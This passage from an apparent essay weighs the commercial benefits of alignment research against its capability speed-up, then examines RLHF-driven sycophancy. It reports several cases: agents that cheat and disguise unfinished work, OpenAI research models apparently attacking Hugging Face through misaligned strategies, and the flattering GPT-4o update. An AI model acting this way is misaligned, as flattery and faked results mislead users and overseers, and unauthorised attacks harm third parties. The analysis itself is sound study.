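Companies can also underinvest in reliability that customers do want, if customers can't observe it before they buy. In the earlier example of an agent that sometimes cheats, the average task was worth 20 − 120c dollars at a cheating rate of c. An agent that cheats on 1% of tasks is worth $18.80 a task, and one that cheats on 10% is worth $8. If half the agents are of each kind and they can't be told apart, buyers will pay at most the average, $13.40. A developer that spends money to reduce cheating from 10% to 1% therefore can't charge more for its agent.

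Buyers learn from experience, but slowly. Even a customer who noticed every cheat would have a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 tasks from an agent that cheats on 1% of them, and a 13% chance if the rate were 2%. Many cheats also go unnoticed for some time, because the agent is trying to make the work look finished.

An independent test such as Gray Swan's can therefore encourage reliability as well as measure it. Once buyers can compare cheating rates, a developer can earn more by lowering its own. In Skade's terms, the test raises the commercial return on safety, so companies spend more on it instead of less. Outside funding for good public tests may benefit users in a way that outside funding for the repairs themselves often doesn't. A poor test, however, could encourage companies to improve their scores without making their products more reliable.

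### Failures in more capable systems

Customers are even less likely to pay to prevent failures that no product has yet. A company may prepare for such failures because it hopes to sell more capable systems later, but a competitor that spends the money on this year's product may win the customers first. A company's losses are also limited, so a disaster that would bankrupt it costs its shareholders the same whether it does $2 trillion or $200 trillion of damage. They therefore have too little reason to prevent the larger one.

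The Hugging Face incident was a failure of this kind, though a much smaller one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* traces it mainly to a highly capable research model that only OpenAI could use. OpenAI at first treated the incident as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had attacked Hugging Face because they resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. No customer could have complained about the model beforehand or switched to a safer one, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI trained it.

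OpenAI could investigate afterwards, pause some of its training and pay for better safeguards. Commercial incentives can work reasonably well when a company survives its mistakes and can learn from them. They protect much less well against a first failure too severe for anyone to correct, which is the kind that most worries people who fund alignment research to reduce existential risk.

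## The view that commercial usefulness is a cost

People who hold this view accept that alignment research has made AI products better, but they count this improvement against the research. They argue that a more useful chatbot attracts customers and investors, and that its developer spends much of the money on more capable models. They expect this to bring AI that could cause a catastrophe sooner, leaving people less time to prepare for it.

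Nielsen (2025) makes this case at length in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that RLHF was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT because earlier chatbots were often offensive. ChatGPT's success, he says, helped start a heavily funded race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task. He expects better alignment techniques to keep making more powerful systems acceptable to customers, governments and the media, so that companies can go on building and selling them.

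Nielsen's conclusion depends on his view of the main danger. Many alignment researchers worry most about AI that escapes human control, while he worries about the power that AI gives to whoever uses it. A system that understands biology well enough to cure diseases could also help someone design a pandemic, even if it does exactly what its user intends. Companies can train models to refuse, but other people can undo that training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. If Nielsen is right, alignment does little about the largest danger, and even a small speed-up could outweigh its benefits. For someone who thinks loss of control is the larger danger, the case for alignment research is much stronger.

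*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the same effect as an achievement. It credits safety training with expanding AI use worldwide and allowing companies to release increasingly capable systems to the public.

Alignment research could also speed up AI development without adding to customer demand. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that developers can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research, so unsolved alignment problems may slow progress. A company that trusts its coding agents can let them do more of its research.

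### A test for safety projects

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externality" for an advance in general AI ability that safety research causes as a side effect. Suppose two methods each raise a model's score on a safety test by ten points, but the second also makes the model better at reasoning and coding. Hendrycks and Mazeika would call only the first a clear gain for safety, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage.

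Hendrycks and Mazeika give preference training as one example of the problem. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them can amount to making it smarter. They suggest training models on lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of on preferences about tasks. They also advise researchers who want truthful models to work on calibration and honesty, and to leave accuracy to the rest of the field.

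They also provide a questionnaire for safety researchers about their own projects. Researchers tick one box if the work advances general goals, such as "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness", and another if it makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already study. InstructGPT would get both ticks. Each tick is some evidence, though not decisive, that the project fails to improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

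A different box counts against projects that make AI much less useful, because companies under competitive pressure won't adopt the results unless regulation forces them to. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. The classifier becomes harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, and costs considerably more to train. Adversarial training improves the balance between safety and capabilities, but most companies that classified images at the time didn't use it. To do well on the whole questionnaire, a project has to be practical enough for companies to adopt, but it can't make their products much more capable.

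Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) filled in the questionnaire for *HarmBench*, their standard way to compare programs that search for inputs that make a model misbehave. They acknowledged that such programs could make AI more reliable, "creating stronger economic incentives to deploy AIs in more autonomous settings", but thought the protection against malicious use outweighed this at the time. The incentive is probably stronger now that robustness determines whether a company can let an agent read its email unattended.

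Ren and colleagues later proposed a stricter rule, which defines safety research by goals that researchers can use data to separate from general progress in AI. Helpfulness in conversation would not meet it, since it closely tracked general ability in their results.

### Estimates of the speed-up

How much this matters depends on how much sooner dangerous AI arrives as a result. Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate this in their 2023 exchange about RLHF. Their figures are guesses, and Christiano described some of his as wild guesses.

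Habryka thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano first called this totally unreasonable. He pointed out that GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and much else had also affected AI investment, and that crediting each cause with a huge effect would soon account for far more investment than there was.

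Habryka and Christiano were using different definitions. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that, a share Christiano readily accepted. They still disagreed about how much time the money would save.

| Who made the guess | Cause of the speed-up | Powerful AI arrives sooner by | Main assumption |
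|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | a few days | He sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years |
| Christiano | 2–5% more investment | 1–2 weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasts one year | Extra money has diminishing returns |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | People would soon have noticed how good language models were anyway |
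| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | This money does 3–5 times as much to hasten powerful AI as other AI investment, and ChatGPT may have greatly intensified the race |

Christiano's figures are at least consistent with one another. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days.

His conversion of money into time also looks reasonable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a later period of AI development and assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress. If investment in 2023 worked the same way, 2% to 5% more investment would have raised the pace by about 1% to 2.5% and saved four to nine days over a year. With Habryka's multiplier, the extra money would count as 6% to 25% more investment and save 11 to 43 days. To reach 8 to 16 weeks, the increase would have to last longer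 than a year, or the race would have to add much more.

An early lead can also shrink. In the same model, research capacity doubles every year, so after three years developers can do in less than a day what took a week at the start. A week gained in 2023 would therefore make a system due in 2026 arrive less than a day sooner. This assumes that the early gain doesn't change how fast capacity grows. If early success makes investment grow faster, as Habryka feared, the lead can grow instead.

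Another reader thought Habryka's total was far too high because large companies couldn't hire people and buy equipment that quickly. The reader guessed about $50 billion for the major companies in 2023, and $10 billion would be a fifth of that. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion partly as a share of his larger total, so a lower total might reduce it as well.

The estimates for ChatGPT also overstate the effect of RLHF alone. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make its share of his estimate at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought imitation learning would have done nearly as well, so RLHF would account for very little of the one to four weeks.

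Christiano also has a general reason to expect safety research to speed up AI progress only slightly. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. If they were 2% of AI researchers, and each did a tenth as much for capabilities as the others, they would account for about 0.2% of progress, or less than a day per year. But a rare discovery could matter far more than this average suggests. Habryka argued that the effects of AI products are so unequal that a single one could account for much of the total. Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can outweigh the average.

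### What lost time costs

Losing a few weeks matters more if researchers have no time to spare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to use each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. AI could speed up safety research too, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. Governments and other institutions may not speed up at all.

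A project can help safety more than it helps capabilities and still make a catastrophe more likely, which is a problem for researchers who defend their projects on that basis. Suppose dangerous AI is 15 years away, and making it safe requires a series of studies that takes 15 years because each depends on the last, plus a great deal of other work that many people can do at once. If a project completed a large part of this other work but brought dangerous AI forward by a month, the series of studies would finish a month too late.

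Christiano doubts that time lost early matters so much. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, because they can't study realistic forms of deception and reward hacking until then. His team's disappointing follow-up work on GPT-3 is consistent with this. If he is right, losing a week in 2018 did little harm. By the same reasoning, losing a week now does more harm, so an estimate of how harmless RLHF was doesn't apply to commercially useful alignment research in 2026.

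Christiano also argues that holding back a useful method leads to a faster jump later. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then rushed to invest when they found out. He would much rather the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If companies are already spending billions on training, they have less room to suddenly spend more when the systems become dangerous. He thinks effects like this cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

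One reader replied that it would be even better if everyone used the delay to decide not to rush. That is true, but withholding RLHF wouldn't by itself produce that decision. Christiano compares slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. This might keep taxes down, but it makes the existing ones worse for everyone who pays them.

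### Visible failures as warnings

Better products may also increase danger by making AI look safer than it is. Skade compares safety effort to a thermostat. When AI systems fail publicly, companies, governments and voters worry more and put more effort into safety. This prevents failures, people relax, and the effort falls again. Research that removes visible failures while AI is still too weak to take over the world may therefore remove the pressure for regulation that would be needed later.

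The attack on Hugging Face is Skade's main example of a useful warning. He would like more such warnings, as long as people can contain the damage, because they might persuade governments to agree on a treaty. He therefore prefers research that demonstrates problems or matters only for more powerful systems over research that makes current models behave well. He calls the harm from suppressing warnings small, partly because an early failure that nobody prevents might prompt safety work that prevents a bigger, more persuasive failure.

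But failures that serve as warnings also harm people, and someone who cares mainly about people alive now can't treat that harm as a minor detail. The public also learns little about catastrophic risk from many of these failures. A judge may fine a lawyer over a court citation that an AI invented, but that gives a government little reason to negotiate a treaty.

Christiano considers a related worry, that RLHF hides problems developers would otherwise have to fix more deeply. He replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study those problems, and that developers who ran into such failures would adopt RLHF later or find another superficial fix. He thinks it is unreasonably optimistic to expect superficial failures to force people to find deep solutions.

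It is unclear whether ChatGPT made regulation more or less likely. One participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that ChatGPT and the new image generators would alarm the public and increase support for regulation, and that Google and Microsoft might welcome rules that burdened smaller competitors more. Habryka instead expected a race between two such powerful companies to make regulation harder to pass.

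Safety research can also lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that developers will accept more risk than is good for society because they don't fully account for the lives that would be lost in a catastrophe. Suppose a company will release a powerful system if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, but society would be better off waiting until it is below 1%. The risk is 15%, and safety research reduces it to 9%. If the company would otherwise have waited, the research has led to a release with a 9% risk. If competition would have forced the release at 15% anyway, the research has cut the risk by six percentage points.

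### Safer methods that companies want

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, sees commercial usefulness as an advantage. In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, it argues that companies will build ever more capable AI whatever safety researchers do, so the best safety method would also improve performance. Companies would then have to adopt it to stay competitive, even if they cared nothing about existential risk. AE Studio's ideal is a technique that eliminates existential risk and improves AI so much that no company could compete without it.

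Many alignment researchers are open to alignment research that might also advance capabilities. AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed that people should avoid it. The respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work.

*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), also by AE Studio, compares alignment with solar power. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30, so people who don't care about the climate buy them to save money. The comparison leaves out that a solar panel helps the climate when it replaces a coal plant, while a more useful AI system may simply add to the amount of AI in the world and pay for a more dangerous successor. An AE Studio author replied to critics that, because it is uncertain when superintelligence will arrive, it was better to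 make sure alignment advances. One reader answered that the arrival date also depends on what researchers do.

A method doesn't have to improve a product for companies to adopt it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to add and barely reduces performance. Its own technique adds artificial text to a model's training data, needs no new algorithm and slightly reduces general ability. Companies may adopt such methods even if the methods don't bring in the extra revenue that worries Nielsen.

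A reader of AE Studio's 2024 essay made the more basic objection that alignment work may make the average AI product more useful while safe AI remains harder to build than unsafe AI. Good steering helps sell cars, but a car with airbags still costs more to make than the same car without them. AE Studio accepted the distinction and replied that it hopes for techniques powerful enough to make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI.

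RLHF is weak evidence that such techniques exist, because a product sells mostly on its typical behaviour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI research improves average performance, while alignment researchers have to limit the worst outcomes, including those caused by an attacker or the system itself. If a model passes a safety test 99.9% of the time, the failures in the other 0.1% matter most. Safety in this stricter sense still seems to reduce general performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best methods for reducing this loss, known as the alignment tax, still leave a slight one. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that improved safety more also did more damage to the model's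 other abilities.

### Earlier products and earlier danger

Someone who judges research over a short horizon has to count both the benefits and the harms of a speed-up. A method that arrives a month early gives users an extra month of better products, but if it also brings dangerous AI forward, the same people face the danger sooner.

Making powerful AI arrive sooner can do two kinds of harm. Suppose it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a useful product brings it forward by two weeks without changing that chance. Each person then loses 10% of two weeks, or 1.4 days of life on average. If the lost two weeks also leave people less prepared, the chance goes up, which is likely to matter more because each person who dies may lose decades. But an earlier arrival could also help people now living, because powerful AI that turns out well could bring medical treatments in time to save some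 who would otherwise have died.

The discount for work that companies would have done anyway also applies to both benefits and harms. If safety researchers get credit for only one year of better chatbots, they deserve blame only for the speed-up from having RLHF a year early, not for everything that followed ChatGPT.

However, the benefit and the speed-up needn't be proportional. Better safeguards against weapons help people who will never buy the product, and they attract less investment than a better coding agent does. Free products complicate this. Their users may gain a lot while the company earns little, but they can still attract investment, as ChatGPT did long before most of its users paid anything.

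## Whether what users prefer is good for them

The case for counting users' gains depends on the assumption that what people choose or pay for makes them better off. That assumption is reasonable for a kettle but less safe for a chatbot, because developers train chatbots to win people's approval, and people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.

Suppose someone asks whether to confront a colleague over a remark that the colleague probably meant kindly. A chatbot that says the user's anger is justified may get a thumbs-up, even though its answer may make the user's week at work much worse. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A survey of what people would pay for the chatbot could count the flattery as a benefit.

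### How training on approval leads to flattery

Sycophancy starts with the raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters are more likely to prefer an answer that fits the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it is. The reward model learns this preference along with everything else the raters like, and training then makes it stronger. If training continued until the reward could rise no further, each answer's probability would change in proportion to its score:

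new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the score and β is the penalty strength from the earlier reward formula. For example, suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Raters prefer agreement only slightly, choosing it in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5.

| Penalty (β) | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Chance that the model agrees |
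|---|---|---|
| before training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model, although real training usually stops well before the limit that the formula describes, even when the penalty is small. If raters favour corrections instead, training makes the model correct people more often. If the starting model never agrees with a false belief, training has no such agreement to amplify.

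How strongly raters feel also matters. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. Agreeing answers then score about 0.1 lower on average (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 2.9 ≈ −0.1), so light training would reduce agreement even though raters usually preferred it. Heavy training is less predictable because it favours the highest-scoring answers, so a few especially charming false ones can reverse the result.

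Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, and for each one generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on these questions and fell on the others.

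Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the misconception. They haven't tested this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the person who asked.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

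For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked useful by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before a release measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on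 Monday.

OpenAI's trial with real users favoured a product that the company withdrew within days, although an economist would normally treat such a trial as good evidence of what users want. Users' feedback after the release also helped change OpenAI's mind, which suggests that people may like flattery in a short trial but object once they have seen more of it or other people have pointed it out.

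### What flattering models do to people's judgement

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was. Eleven leading models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

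Experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the difference that sycophancy made, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Effect of the sycophantic version on | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
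|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People given the flattering chatbot were less inclined to make peace, and they liked the chatbot more. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined disputes, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. In a third experiment, with 801 people, sycophancy affected participants' judgement about as much whether they thought the reply came from a person or from AI.

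These effects are differences between two extremes, a flattering chatbot and a critical one. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the research, the critical chatbot in the real-conflict experiment was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No participants used a neutral chatbot or went without one, so the flattery may account for only part of the gap. No independent judge assessed who was to blame in the real conflicts, and some may not have called for an apology.

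*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased. Validation made these chatbots enjoyable, but one-sided facts changed participants' attitudes, which suggests that a developer could keep a friendly tone and still present both sides.

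A model can mislead people without flattering them or telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, the chatbot gave another set that followed the rule. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which seems to confirm the guess, whereas 2, 8, 14 would have shown that it was wrong.

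Only 5.9% of people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers. The ordinary version did no better than one told to confirm people's guesses (8.4%). A version that praised people enthusiastically did slightly better (11.8%), so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the praise. The gap between 5.9% and 29.5% may be somewhat overstated, because more people dropped out of the group that saw random sets. The task also suits the argument unusually well, since confirming examples are rarely so useless in ordinary life. But *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) also found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' mistaken beliefs in problem-solving tasks.

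### Evidence that sycophantic advice can still help

The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which included a group with no AI. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

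The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's first inclination. It still reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth, though the gap would have grown if they had taken those considerations at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to grow. The chatbot also made answers more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on tasks that had a right answer.

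The likely explanation is that people expect a chatbot to side with them and allow for that bias, while still learning from the facts and objections it mentions. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no AI, so the extra sycophancy removed the benefit. People who used AI less than once a week also benefited less from the ordinary chatbot, perhaps because they hadn't learned to allow for its bias.

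These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a sycophantic chatbot can be better than no adviser and worse than a franker one. The topic may also matter, since someone deciding how to invest has less pride at stake than someone who has just quarrelled with a sister. The comparison with a franker chatbot is more relevant to judging alignment research, because the question is how much the training improved the product, not whether people should have chatbots.

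### Whether users reward flattery

The evidence suggests that people don't always prefer more flattery, which would limit the competitive pressure on companies to provide it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also tested 102 other models and found that all were sycophantic, but that newer ones had not become more so since 2024.

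Users seem to penalise a model for being franker than they are used to. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how often GPT-5.4-mini stuck to the truth under different instructions when a user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

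They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of these versions or with a mildly sycophantic one. Another 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and rated the ordinary and sycophantic versions about equally. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions, though with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest differences.

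A company that relied on these ratings would have no reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic, but it would have a reason not to make it more accurate under pressure. Users' approval may therefore keep products about as sycophantic as they are now. This is less alarming than if companies competed to make their products ever more flattering, but it still means that willingness to pay can undervalue a real improvement.

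### When people would be better off without a product they value

Before chatbots were popular, economists had found a gap between how much money people want for giving up a product and how the product affects them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Half of the users had wanted about $100 or more to deactivate. Those who stopped gained about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. This is a small improvement, but losing a product worth $100 a month to its users should presumably leave them worse off. Afterwards they used Facebook less and asked for less money to give it up again.

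The Facebook results suggest that habit explains some of the money people asked for to give up AI in the survey behind the consumer surplus figures, and that many would ask for less after a month without it. But people care about more than mood. Those who left Facebook also knew less about the news, and someone may sensibly keep a tool that makes them better informed or better at their job without making them happier.

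There is little direct evidence on chatbots. Zhao and colleagues found that people became less lonely when they stopped using AI assistants, which resembles the Facebook result. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which people who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But this may be because lonely people turn to chatbots more often. The kind of chatbot the researchers assigned made no significant difference.

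Another problem arises when people use a product mainly because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found that many TikTok and Instagram users valued their accounts but wished the platforms didn't exist. On average, American college students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to give up Instagram, if other students kept using them. If the other students would leave too, the average user was willing to pay $28 for everyone to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

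The AI survey asked only the first kind of question, about giving up AI while everybody else keeps it. Imagine ten applicants for one job who all use a chatbot to polish their letters. Each might want $50 to give it up, since a plain letter would look poor beside the other nine. If all ten lost it, their chances would be the same as before, so the survey would record $500 of benefit where the applicants as a group had gained nothing. (The employer might gain from clearer letters, or lose a useful sign of who writes well.)

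How much of AI's value to users comes from competing with others depends on what they use it for. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, more than 80% of users looked for information with AI and 54% used it for writing. A parent who uses a chatbot to explain the Moon landing to a child gains just as much whether or not other parents have one. Competition probably explains more of AI's value for job applications, coursework and some office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not a full welfare analysis and leaves out side effects such as "digital addiction".

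### The lawsuits against OpenAI

A survey of current users can also miss rare but severe harms. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that it would win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the suits also allege the chatbot coached people to kill themselves. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

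The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and many of the incidents in the October suits may date from before then. If even a few of the allegations are true, the harm to those users and their families should be counted, and an average of what satisfied users would pay does not include it.

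### Crediting the repair as well as the fault

Alignment researchers developed training on human preferences, so they bear some responsibility for its side effects. They have also done much of the work to find and reduce those effects. Before OpenAI released its flattering update, Sharma and colleagues had published their evidence that raters favour agreement. Later researchers use their tests, among others.

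Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.5 would exactly cancel the raters' bias, so the model would still agree 20% of the time, as it did before training. They prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, a correction of this form changes the model's other behaviour least. But developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a model endorses a belief only through which facts it mentions. A model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

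OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised to change training to steer models away from flattery. Public embarrassment was evidently enough to prompt these commitments. Companies have much less reason to act on milder sycophancy that nobody complains about, so outside research on it is less likely to replace work they would have done anyway.

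A fair estimate counts both the harm done by preference training and the benefit of later fixing it. Suppose preference training makes a chatbot worth $4 a month more to a user but also does $1 a month of harm through flattery, and later research removes the flattery. The training alone is worth $3 a month and the fix adds $1, for a total of $4. Counting the fix but not the harm would overstate the total as $5.

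### Improvements that users would want if they knew the facts

One way to sort the benefits is to ask whether users would still value an improvement if they fully understood it. Flattery often fails this test. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who lost motivation when they realised that its praise for their work had been empty. Other users valued the validation even though they knew it was flattery, and some found it therapeutic. That comfort is a benefit, so it would be wrong to count all agreeableness as harm.

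Reducing false answers is clearly good for users as well as something they prefer. A lawyer who learns that a chatbot's citations are genuine has no reason to value it less. Nor do users have reason to think less of a coding agent when they learn that it repairs the software instead of altering the tests, or of an email assistant when they learn that it ignores a stranger's instructions. Researchers can also check these improvements without asking whether anyone liked the answer. Users' ratings probably undervalue them, because a false answer can please someone who never finds out it is false, and "I don't know" rarely pleases anybody.

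Following instructions is mostly good for users too, since a parent who asks for an explanation suitable for a six-year-old wants one. The doubtful gains are those that show up only in people's ratings, such as a warmer tone, longer answers or a greater sense of being understood. Some of the higher bids in Kirk and colleagues' experiment may reflect gains of this kind.

Accuracy alone doesn't remove the problem. Every set of numbers that Batista and Griffiths' chatbots were supposed to give followed the hidden rule, yet most people still got the rule wrong. A chatbot that never invented facts could still mislead its users by choosing the true ones they wanted to hear.

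## How large the benefit is under different assumptions

To put a figure on the everyday benefits, an evaluator has to estimate how much users gain from AI in a year, what share of that gain depends on the research, and how much sooner the research made it available:

counted benefit = yearly user surplus × share due to the research × years brought forward

There are surveys for the first number, an experiment or two for the second, and only guesses for the third.

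### Why only the interval counts

Suppose an improvement to chatbots is worth $12 billion a year to users. Safety researchers produce it in January, and without them a company would have produced it in April. Users gain $3 billion from having it three months early. The research adds nothing after April, even if people use the improvement for decades, because they would have had it by then anyway. If nobody else would ever have produced it, users gain the full $12 billion every year, or $60 billion over five years.

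An evaluator who is unsure which of these is true should average the benefits, weighted by probability. If there is a 90% chance that a company would have followed in three months and a 10% chance that none would have done so within five years, the expected benefit over those years is 0.9 × $3 billion + 0.1 × $60 billion, or $8.7 billion, most of which comes from the unlikely case. Research that companies might never do can therefore be worth more to users than a bigger improvement that several companies are about to make.

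Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages charitable donations, applies the same reasoning to vaccines, which somebody else would probably have found later. It adds that the benefit can continue past the date of that later discovery, because the money that would have paid for it can go to other medical research. This effect fades as total research funding grows. An AI company that is spared some work can also spend the money it saves on something else, but Skade expects it to choose capabilities, so the lasting effect might be harmful.

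The interval before someone else would have found the same thing depends on how many other people are looking for it. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* points out that some inventions could have been made a century earlier, whereas a large research community tends to duplicate work, so being first adds relatively little. Few people worked on training language models with human preferences in 2019. By 2025, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly in AI companies, were improving models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs. A new method for making chatbots more helpful therefore probably has a much shorter lead today than it would have had in 2019.

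### Two cases for American users

The two cases below use deliberately generous and deliberately stingy inputs. Every input is an assumption.

| Assumed input | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly surplus of US users | $183 billion | $16 billion |
| Share due to the research | 20% | 5% |
| Time brought forward | 3 months | 1 week |
| **Counted benefit** | **about $9 billion** | **about $15 million** |

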